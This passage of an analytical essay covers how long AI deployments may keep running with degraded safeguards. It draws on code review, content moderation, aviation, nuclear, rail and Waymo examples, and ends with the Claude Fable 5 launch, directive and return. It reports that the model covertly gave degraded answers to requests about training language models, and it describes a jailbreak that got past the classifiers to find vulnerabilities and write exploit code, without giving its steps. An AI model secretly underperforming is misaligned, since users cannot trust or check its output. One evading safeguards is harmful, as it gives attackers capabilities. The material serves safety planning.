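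### What happened to code review when output doubled

Software companies provide unusually good evidence on overloaded reviewers, because code review leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

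The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of changes at first and 21% later, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

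Despite this, the share of reverts, which are changes that reverse earlier ones, fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the following week or two. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Other findings suggest that reviewers still cared. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

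The stable share of changes that were reverted is reassuring only about problems that someone noticed soon and chose to undo. A security hole does not lead to a revert until someone discovers it. An engineer may also fix a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. Code that works but is hard to understand may not be reverted either, even though it slows down everyone who edits it later. He et al. acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

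The number of bad changes can also rise while their share of all changes falls. AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied the average developer's changes by an estimated 1.8 and reverts by an estimated 1.4. The share of changes that were reverted fell, but the company still had more bad changes to deal with. If each bad change can cause an outage, their number matters more than their share.

The study also cannot show why the share stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. A company would need to know which explanation is right before copying this arrangement. For an agent that issues refunds, the equivalent measure would be even weaker, because money sent to a fraudster's account may be impossible to recover and nobody may ever report the loss.

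Review has thinned in open-source projects too. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI-related code from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with late 2025 to mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as before. But by June 2026, reviewers of these changes wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, comments fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate. A project that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed most of this decline.

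Human review was rarest for the accounts that submitted the most. Among 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in one quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. Fewer comments do not prove that people read less carefully, since AI may now fix small errors before a reviewer sees the code. Still, two different kinds of record from two different settings both suggest that human review has weakened.

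### Signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper based on earlier research rather than a new experiment, argues that the number of cases is only part of the problem. People who have to approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Over time, they also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the machine becomes able to do more.

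Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Review would then get harder as reviewers got worse at it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can evaluate a search result when they are ready, whereas an agent needs decisions while it is carrying out a plan with many steps. This distinction is reasonable, but much of the evidence on people who supervise AI agents is recent or self-reported, so the long-term effect is uncertain.

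The paper lists signs of fading attention that a company can look for in its records:

- Reviewers take less time per case but approve the same share.
- They take no longer over complicated cases than over simple ones.
- They disagree with the agent less and less often.
- They stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

All of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a better agent or more experienced reviewers. Planting known errors among the real cases is a more direct test, just as it is for a classifier. The company could plant six an hour, which would add 1% to the load and produce 48 test cases in an eight-hour shift. A team that normally catches 90% would miss about five in a shift, but about 14 if fatigue reduced its catch rate to 70%. That difference is large enough to notice by the end of the day.

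Each of the 35 reviewers would see only one or two planted errors per shift, which is enough to judge the team but not the individual. That may be an advantage, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to rate people's performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approvals. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of refunds processed has a reason to approve them without checking carefully.

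For work that is harder to mark as right or wrong, such as the design of a large piece of software, Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company pauses their work on it and any release that depends on it. If the examination does not take place by its deadline, the same restrictions apply until it does. Nobody has tried these examinations yet.

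The company's scope rule needs both utilization and the catch rate on planted errors to deal with partial failure. For example, the rule could require the software to withdraw enough tasks to bring utilization back to 80% if it stays above 90% for an hour. If the team's catch rate falls below a set minimum, human review counts as failed, even if the queue is short.

### Content moderators in March 2020

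Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the large social media platforms sent many of their content moderators home and relied more on automated systems. YouTube warned that it would remove some videos that did not break its rules. It reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, compared with about 6.1 million in the previous three months. When users appealed, YouTube restored the video about half the time, up from about a quarter.

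The higher success rate of appeals suggests that the automated systems made more mistakes, but users appealed only a small fraction of removals, so we can't tell from it how many videos YouTube removed wrongly. YouTube had handed review to AI and chosen to block too much rather than too little. It limited the damage from mistakes by usually not issuing a strike unless a person had reviewed the video. Strikes can eventually lead to a user losing their channel. An AI company could similarly let an untested AI reviewer hold a payment but not close the customer's account.

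### Flight cuts when air traffic controllers were short

During the US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, air traffic controllers worked without pay from October 3, and a growing number of facilities were short-staffed. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights at 40 busy airports between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The cuts were to start at 4% on November 7 and rise to 6% on November 11, 8% on November 13 and 10% on November 14. An airline that exceeded its limit risked a fine of up to $75,000 per flight.

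The order also listed services that a short-staffed facility could stop providing, including practice approaches and radar assistance for pilots flying by sight, and support for parachute jumps. Commercial space launches could take place only at night. The list resembles an entry in a scope table because it names in advance the tasks that controllers may drop to protect more important ones.

The FAA reduced air traffic while it still considered the risk under control. It cited voluntary safety reports from October and signs of stress in its safety data, and said that staff shortages were causing fatigue. It could instead have let controllers handle the same traffic with less attention to each aircraft, which would have been like having reviewers work faster.

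The cuts never reached 10%. FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) held them at 6% from November 13. Alerts that a facility lacked the controllers for normal service, known as "staffing triggers", had fallen from a peak of 81 to four, according to Mahomet Daily, a local news site. The new order allowed a return to normal only once Congress had restored funding and the FAA was confident that the stress had eased enough. The second condition is sensible because returning staff may still be tired.

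The case has limits as a model for AI companies. The FAA improvised the flight cuts after more than a month of strain, and neither order includes a calculation linking the 10% or 6% figure to the number of missing controllers. There is also no way to tell whether the cuts prevented an accident.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that some of the delays added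 to congestion.

A queue can fail abruptly. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic lights went dark at about noon and that there were no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though not all were at dark traffic lights. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

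Staff had to retrieve the others by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals after a city hearing in March 2026. It also reported that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and that one of the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Cars normally request help independently of one another, so a small team can serve a large fleet. During the blackout, hundreds of cars requested the same help at once. The system was designed to make them wait, which would have been harmless for a car parked at the kerb but not for one stopped at a junction. An AI agent that stops for approval halfway through a database change could cause similar problems.

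Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which lets it respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, and cars there then ask for confirmation less often. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and is adapting them to its present scale. Asking less often removes unnecessary work if the cars handle dark signals well without help. But it shortens the queue by reducing checks, as raising a classifier's threshold would, so it is safe only if the checks rarely changed what the cars did. Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car to wait.

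Other basic figures are missing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. Whether that is enough depends on how many requests each car makes and how long each one takes to answer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that when Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies developing self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, none disclosed how often their remote assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how close the assistants are to falling behind.

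## How long restricted operation may last and how failures combine

The company's scope table sets out what the agent may do when the classifier, the monitor or the reviewers fail, but not how long the company may keep running that way. Each entry also needs a time limit, because restrictions rarely bring the risk fully back to normal, and the extra risk may be negligible over a weekend but serious over many months.

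The longer a restriction lasts, the more likely it is that another safeguard will fail before it ends. Suppose one of the three safeguards is down, and each of the other two has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 2% over one day and 45% over 30 days. A deadline for ending the restriction also gives the company a reason to make the repair. Without one, staff get used to the workaround and keep putting off the repair to do more urgent work.

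Aviation limits how long restricted operation may last through repair categories, which give an airline three, ten or 120 days to fix most items. Nuclear regulators also set fixed time limits but let plants calculate some of them from risk, which makes the nuclear method easier to adapt to a new industry.

### Completion times in nuclear plants

Every US nuclear plant has technical specifications as part of its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These include limiting conditions for operation, which state the minimum equipment that must work while the reactor runs. Surveillance requirements specify which tests the operators must carry out and how often. If the plant no longer meets a limiting condition, the specifications list the actions the operators must take and a completion time for each. If they miss a completion time, they generally have to shut the reactor down.

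Emergency power is a typical example. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, so a plant usually has two connections to the outside grid and two diesel generators. The NRC's model specifications for a common type of Westinghouse reactor contain the following deadlines, though individual plants may have changed them.

| Situation | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
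| One generator fails | Check that the outside power lines are available | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| One generator fails | Rule out the same fault in the other generator, or test it | 24 hours |
| One generator fails | Restore the failed generator | 72 hours |
| Both generators fail | Restore one of them | 2 hours |
| Operators miss a deadline above | Shut down the reactor, then cool it | 6 hours, then 36 hours from the start |

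The operators have three days to restore one generator but only two hours if both fail. They also have to consider whether the cause of one generator's failure has affected the other. The Spanair mechanics had no such instruction for the overheated probe. If the specifications provide no action for a situation, the operators have one hour to start preparing for a shutdown, which resembles the scope rule's default for unlisted states.

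The completion time starts when someone discovers the fault, which may be long after it began. Suppose operators test a generator every 30 days and it breaks at a random moment in between. If only the test can reveal the fault, the generator will have been broken for 15 days on average before the three-day limit starts. A short repair deadline therefore does little good if tests are rare.

### Completion times based on calculated risk

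Engineers originally set most completion times by judgment. Plant operators can now argue for different times using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident and how often each combination should occur. The model estimates the yearly rate of core damage (severe overheating of the fuel) with everything working, and the higher rate with a given item out of service. Multiplying the difference between these rates by the length of the outage gives the extra probability of core damage.

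NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) is the regulator's guide to such changes. For a permanent change to a completion time, the extra risk from a single outage counts as small under the guide if the outage adds less than one in a million to the probability of core damage and less than one in ten million to the probability of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. For a one-time change, both limits may be up to ten times higher if the plant takes effective steps to reduce the risk. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a revised edition, which covers changes to test frequencies as well as completion times.

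A plant that wants a longer completion time must meet the threshold for a single outage and show that its average yearly risk stays acceptable, since the same item may fail many times. It must also identify other equipment that would be dangerous to take out of service during the outage, and have a way to spot risky combinations as they arise.

Some plants go further and calculate the completion time for the equipment that is out of service at that moment. They follow a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, that the NRC accepted in 2007. The time runs out when the extra probability of core damage reaches one in 100,000, when the extra probability of a large early release reaches one in a million, or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The plant has to take steps to manage the risk once either probability reaches a tenth of its limit. If something else breaks in the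 meantime, the plant has to recalculate the completion time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant's risk of core damage is normally one in 100,000 a year but rises to one in 10,000 a year when a certain pump is broken. The accumulated extra risk reaches one in a million after about four days and one in 100,000 after about 41 days. The plant would have to manage the risk from the fourth day and, because of the 30-day limit, restore the pump by the thirtieth. That limit protects against an overly optimistic risk model and stops a plant from treating a broken pump as part of its normal design.

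### A time limit for the company with one agent

The same reasoning gives a formula for an AI deployment. Let λₙ be the expected number of serious events a year when all safeguards work, and λ_d the number when one has failed and the restrictions for that failure are in force. Over a period of T years, the company expects λₙT events in the normal state and λ_dT in the degraded one. The failure therefore adds (λ_d − λₙ)T events. If the company will accept at most B extra events from one failure, its risk budget, then

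T ≤ B / (λ_d − λₙ)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company normally expects 0.1 serious events a year, or one every ten years. With the classifier down and no restrictions, it expects 1.3 a year, an increase of 1.2. If it sets a budget of 0.01 extra events per failure, it accepts one extra serious event for every hundred failures. The time limit is then 0.01 / 1.2 years, or about three days.

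If replacing free-text chat with menus cuts the degraded rate to 0.13, the limit becomes 0.01 / 0.03 years, or about 122 days. Cutting the degraded risk by nine-tenths makes the time limit 40 times longer because only the risk above the normal level uses up the budget.

The longest limits are the least reliable. If the true rate under the restrictions is 0.16 instead of 0.13, the limit falls from 122 days to 61. If the company estimates that the restrictions reduce the rate to 0.10, the formula gives no limit. A company can hardly tell 0.10 from 0.13 when it expects about one serious event in a decade, so it needs a fixed maximum like the 30 days in the nuclear method.

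The budget also has to cover the time before anyone noticed the failure. If the classifier was down for a day before the company imposed restrictions, that day used about a third of the budget, and the limit under the restrictions falls from 122 days to about 82. If nobody noticed for just over three days, there is no budget left, and the agent should stop until someone repairs the classifier.

A budget for each failure does not limit the total risk over a year. If the classifier fails ten times a year and the company uses the full budget every time, it adds 0.1 serious events a year, which doubles its normal risk. A yearly budget prevents this. Without one, the company would get a new budget with each fault, even if the classifier had worked for only an hour since the last one.

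### Where the rates could come from

The company can estimate the rates of some harms from its own records. If the action monitor stops three wrong payments a week, and staff confirm that all three would otherwise have gone through, the company can expect about three more wrong payments a week without the monitor. This method works for mistakes that are common and easy to recognise, but not for rare disasters or for attackers who would behave differently if they knew the monitor was off.

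The risk model by Clymer and colleagues is a starting point for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse. Without the damage term, their formula gives the expected number of successful misuses a year. The company would calculate this once with the safeguards working and once with the classifier down. Red-teaming in each state can help estimate p(t), the chance of success after a given time. No test can measure a, the number of people who will attempt something terrible in a year, so the company has to rely on expert judgment, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

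An error in *a* changes both rates by the same factor. If attempts are ten times more common than the company believed, the three-day limit should have been about seven hours. If they are ten times rarer, it could have been a month. In either case, the menus make the limit 40 times longer. The company can therefore be more confident in how two restrictions compare than in the number of days either one allows.

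The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is often unrealistic. Someone who needs ten days of help from a model gains little from a two-hour outage, but a thief who wants one fraudulent refund may need only a minute. The rate may also rise during an outage as people discover it and tell others. If the company expects this, it should add up the extra risk hour by hour and end restricted operation when the total reaches the budget.

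Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to react to a rising risk, but call this an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. A plan is safe only if the time the developer needs is shorter than the time the risk allows. If a company needs a month to repair its classifier but the limit is three days, it has to impose restrictions before the repair is finished.

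Given these uncertainties, a company would be unwise to treat a calculated limit of 122 days as a fact. The calculation is more useful for sorting failures into broad classes, such as those that allow hours, days or weeks of restricted operation, and for showing which assumption matters most. AI companies have only a few years of experience with safeguards that they keep replacing, whereas nuclear plants have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail.

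### When two safeguards miss the same thing

Suppose the company has two filters in sequence, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if a single jailbreak beats both filters, the second adds no protection against anyone who uses that jailbreak.

Most pairs of filters probably fall in between. Engineers in the nuclear industry often describe such cases with a beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. If a tenth of each filter's misses are common to both, about 1.8% of harmful requests get through, nearly twice as many as with independent filters. If half are, about 5% get through.

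The company can test whether the two filters fail independently by sending the same 1,000 harmful requests through each one separately. If each filter misses 100 and the failures are independent, both should miss about ten of the same requests. If both miss 60 of the same requests, the filters share a weakness. Like other tests that use planted cases, this one is limited because an attacker will look for the requests that both filters miss, however few there are.

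Independence also affects the time limit. Suppose the system receives ten harmful requests a year, each of which would cause a serious event if it got through. The company has the same budget of 0.01 events and imposes no restrictions.

| State | Events a year, independent filters | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters work | 0.1 | None |
| One has failed | 1 | 4 days |
| Both have failed | 10 | 9 hours |

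Losing one filter adds 0.9 events a year, but losing both adds 9.9, far more than double, because neither filter is left to catch what the other would have stopped. A reader therefore can't infer the nine-hour limit for losing both from two separate entries that each allow four days. If one filter had already been down for two days when the other failed, half the budget would be gone and about four and a half hours would remain.

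Now suppose the filters miss exactly the same requests. The company has one serious event a year whether both filters work or only one does, so according to the formula it could run with one filter forever. The company's mistake was assuming that the filters' misses were independent, which led it to release the system with ten times the risk it had calculated.

Safeguards can also stop running at the same time. If two safeguards are each down 1% of the time, independent outages would overlap for about 53 minutes a year. If every outage has a common cause, such as a failure of the server they share, they overlap for nearly 88 hours. NRC guidance refers engineers to methods for analysing such failures and their "coupling factors", the things that components have in common. Two classifiers might share training data, an underlying model, a cloud provider or the engineer who configures them.

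A company can easily weaken some of these links by updating the classifier and the monitor a few days apart, so that a bad update disables only one of them. Using a different underlying model for each may also help, although models from different developers can have the same blind spots. Links created by workload are harder to remove. When the monitor fails and people have to approve its cases, the extra work may overload them and cause human review to fail too.

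### Tables of permitted combinations

The FAA's circular has one short paragraph on multiple inoperative items. Airline staff "should be aware" of how several failures and deferrals together can affect safety, including further failures during the flight, because a broken part in one system can affect another. The circular gives no method for judging a particular combination. Only some entries on a minimum equipment list, such as the one for the 787's pitot heaters, address combinations.

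Offshore oil and gas companies often put combinations of activities and conditions in a table called a matrix of permitted operations. The rows list activities, such as welding, lifting heavy loads or landing a helicopter. The columns list conditions, such as a broken fire pump, high wind or another activity already under way. Each cell typically shows whether the activity may go ahead, may go ahead with extra precautions, or must wait. *Recommendation 045E Simultaneous Operations* (2021), from the Norwegian industry body Working Together for Safety, includes a matrix for activities carried out at the same time on an installation.

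The explosion on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha on July 6, 1988 shows why activities belong in such a table. The crew had sensibly set the fire pumps to manual start because the intakes could have sucked in divers working in the water, but other work that could cause a fire continued. The pumps had not broken down, but nobody could reach them to start them after the explosion, and the fire killed 167 people.

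An AI company's activities can also be risky in combination even if each is safe alone. The company might introduce a new model, give the agent access to another database, or start a sale that doubles the number of customers. Each could be acceptable when all safeguards are working but a bad idea while the monitor is down. The scope table covers only what the agent may do, so the company would need to add rows for what its staff may change.

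A table that covers safeguard failures two at a time stays manageable. Ten safeguards have 45 pairs, compared with 1,024 possible combinations of working and failed safeguards. But the table can miss a danger that arises only when three safeguards fail together. A company could treat any three simultaneous failures as a state the table doesn't cover and switch the agent off.

### Keeping temporary permissions temporary

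Operators who are given time to fix breakdowns will also use it for planned work. Nuclear plant operators take equipment out of service for maintenance while the reactor runs, as long as they can finish within the completion time. US regulations require them to assess and manage the added risk before they start. This can improve safety, because well-maintained equipment fails less often, and some maintenance is easier to do carefully outside a busy shutdown. But the time allowed for unexpected failures then becomes part of the normal schedule. An AI company might similarly switch off its classifier to install an update, and that downtime should count towards the same yearly budget.

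A temporary permission can also grow through extensions. A US airline can double a ten-day repair interval without asking first, which doubles the extra risk from the failure if the risk per day is constant. The FAA expects an airline's repair programme to state the limit of an extension and the procedure for authorising one. Because a late repair does not make the system any safer, an AI company could usefully require anyone requesting an extension to explain what has changed since the company set the original limit.

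A draft of *Operational Risk Assessment*, from Australia's offshore regulator NOPSEMA, covers safety-critical elements, the equipment that prevents a major accident or limits its effects. When one is impaired, the operator should assess the risk and look for additional controls, but should not use the assessment to justify an intention to continue production. This is sensible because someone who has already decided to continue can usually find a control that makes the risk look acceptable.

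NOPSEMA also gives operators a reason to plan ahead. If an installation's safety case already covers the failure of a safety-critical element, the operator can keep operating under those plans and has less need to revise and resubmit the safety case. Otherwise, a revision may be necessary, depending on the additional controls, the time required and the change in risk. An AI company whose safety case covered the loss of its classifier would likewise have less to debate when that happened.

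### The Southall rail crash

On September 19, 1997, an express train from Swansea to London passed two caution signals and a red one at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died. The express had an Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a caution or red signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Staff had switched off the AWS because of a fault. The train also had a more advanced system that could have stopped it automatically, but nobody had switched it on.

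The driver's failure to respond to the signals was the immediate cause, and the AWS was meant to prevent the consequences of such a lapse. The rules of the time allowed the train to continue with the AWS out of use and did not require the operator to compensate by slowing it down or putting a second person in the cab. The train could therefore carry passengers at up to 125 mph with one driver and no working warning.

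Regulations made in 1999 then led Britain to add another safeguard across the network, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Where it is fitted, TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The rules for running with a defective AWS also became stricter, and by 2018 they limited passenger trains to 40 mph.

Adding equipment did not stop people from driving without it. RAIB (2014), the UK's rail accident investigator, describes a train whose TPWS isolated itself as the driver prepared to leave Paddington station in London. A light flashed in the cab to show this, but the driver set off anyway. The signaller at Greenford wanted to stop the train with an emergency radio call, but his equipment suggested that the message would not reach it, so he did not try. He contacted another signal box, which was able to send one. The warning light left the decision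 to the driver, whereas an interlock could have kept the train from moving. For an AI agent, the automatic restrictions in the scope table work like an interlock.

In 2018 the British rail industry raised the speed limit for trains with defective equipment. *Defective On-Train Equipment*, a case study by the industry's safety body, RSSB, describes how analysts used accident data and five workshops to compare possible responses to a failure. They concluded that passengers could stay on a train with a defective AWS for up to 100 miles, at up to 60 mph instead of 40, because the risk to that train and others on the network was smaller than the risk of transferring the passengers to another train. At 60 mph, passenger trains also kept the full benefit of the part of TPWS that detects excessive speed. The analysts reached the same conclusion for trains with a defective TPWS.

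In effect, RSSB based its risk budget on the risk of stopping the train early. Continuing is better only as long as it adds less risk than stopping would. An AI company can make the same comparison. If it switches off the agent, its staff have to process refunds by hand, and they make mistakes too, especially when they are busy. But when the company assesses the risk of switching off, it should count only harm to customers and others. If it included lost sales, it could justify carrying on after almost any failure.

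The new limits differed by type of train. Freight trains were limited to 50 mph because the industry warned that 60 mph could create additional risks for trains that normally run no faster than that. A 100 mph limit applied to trains on which staff had isolated the device that lowers the arm drawing power from the overhead wires if the arm meets a defect. RSSB considered a request to raise this limit, but it did not have enough data to reach a definite view and left the limit unchanged.

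The current standard, RSSB's *Defective On-Train Equipment* (2025), revised the industry's rules again. According to RSSB's *Defective on-train equipment standards update*, the revision covered the AWS among many other items and aimed to clarify confusing instructions. RSSB estimates that clearer rules could save the industry more than £6 million over five years. Savings are possible because a train company that knows in advance how far a defective train may go has less reason to cancel it out of caution.

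## What AI companies and governments have done when safeguards fell short

A British train operator can look up how far a train may go with a defective warning system. Anthropic and the US government had agreed no such rule in June 2026, when the government learned that researchers had got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The model, which had been out for three days, then went offline for everyone for almost three weeks. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work because they weren't satisfied with their safeguards. In all these AI cases, people chose most of the restrictions after the problem appeared.

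### Claude Fable 5 at its launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers that redirect risky requests to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Deciding which requests are risky is hard. For example, a request to find security flaws in a program could come from its developer or from someone who wants to break into it. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its classifiers block these ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits.

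The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocks a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With the margin, someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches an answer that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway, but the extra blocking also annoys customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example.

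One restriction at launch was hidden from users. When they asked for help with training advanced language models, Fable 5 gave them worse answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". On June 10, a day after the release, the company announced that it would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

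The same objection applies to restrictions that a company imposes after a failure without telling users. An engineer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote some code has no reason to check it more carefully, and a researcher may publish test results under the wrong model's name. Airlines similarly put a placard beside a broken instrument so that pilots know not to rely on it.

### The directive of June 12

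On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive cited national security and required the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

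Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the US directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

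### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower ones. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would, as a standard, stop essentially all new releases by leading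 developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

The government also has a reasonable case. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When someone demonstrates a way past them, a few harmless examples do not show what else the same method could unlock, and finding out takes time. A short restriction during testing could be sensible even if the results are reassuring.

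The form of the restriction is harder to defend. A US citizen could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, so a ban based on nationality did not fit the problem. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time of the June 12 statement, which would have made the problem harder to investigate and fix.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest evidence on either side and is specific enough for outsiders to check. But the company had a large commercial interest in the outcome, and in its first statement it described the technique as finding vulnerabilities without mentioning the exploit code. The government lifted the controls, but this does not settle the dispute, because by then Anthropic had added a classifier and made several promises.

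### Restrictions can be only as narrow as a provider can enforce

The directive covered only some users, but the provider had to apply it to everyone because it could not tell which users were covered. The same thing can happen with any restriction. A company that wants to withdraw service for one topic, country or group of customers has to be able to recognise it quickly and in a way that people can't easily evade. Otherwise, the company has to restrict a larger category that it can recognise.

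On June 26, four days before it lifted the controls, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. A likely reason is that Mythos 5 had only a few users, whom Anthropic already knew by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

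Knowing who the user is can also help when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic notes in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that scientists researching a treatment for a disease sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause it. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to distinguish such a scientist from someone planning an attack, however good the filter is. Anthropic is therefore improving its classifiers and setting up programmes that give wider access to people it trusts.

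A company has to be able to tell its users apart before a safeguard fails. If it has already verified its business customers, it can keep serving them when its misuse classifier goes down and pause access for everyone else. A company that starts collecting documents on the day of the failure may repair the classifier before it has verified anyone. After the Fable 5 directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need internal controls for establishing users' nationality.

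Verifying users' identities in advance has drawbacks. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a database of that many passports would itself be a security risk. Verified users can also share their accounts. A company might do better to prepare a few distinctions it needs anyway, such as those between staff, contracted businesses and anonymous users, and accept that some restrictions will cover more people than necessary.

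### How Fable 5 came back

The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company no longer needed an export licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

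Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique in the Amazon report. The model may still occasionally give some information, which the company considers too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak.

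The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. All users got the stronger model back, but for a somewhat smaller range of tasks than at launch. Anthropic accepted this restriction to address findings it had called minor, and the restriction will remain at least until the company can make the classifier more precise.

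AI companies had no common standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic wrote that without one, developers don't know which findings are most urgent and governments don't know when to act. It began drafting a common scale with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives even experts much more help than existing tools do |
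| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks |
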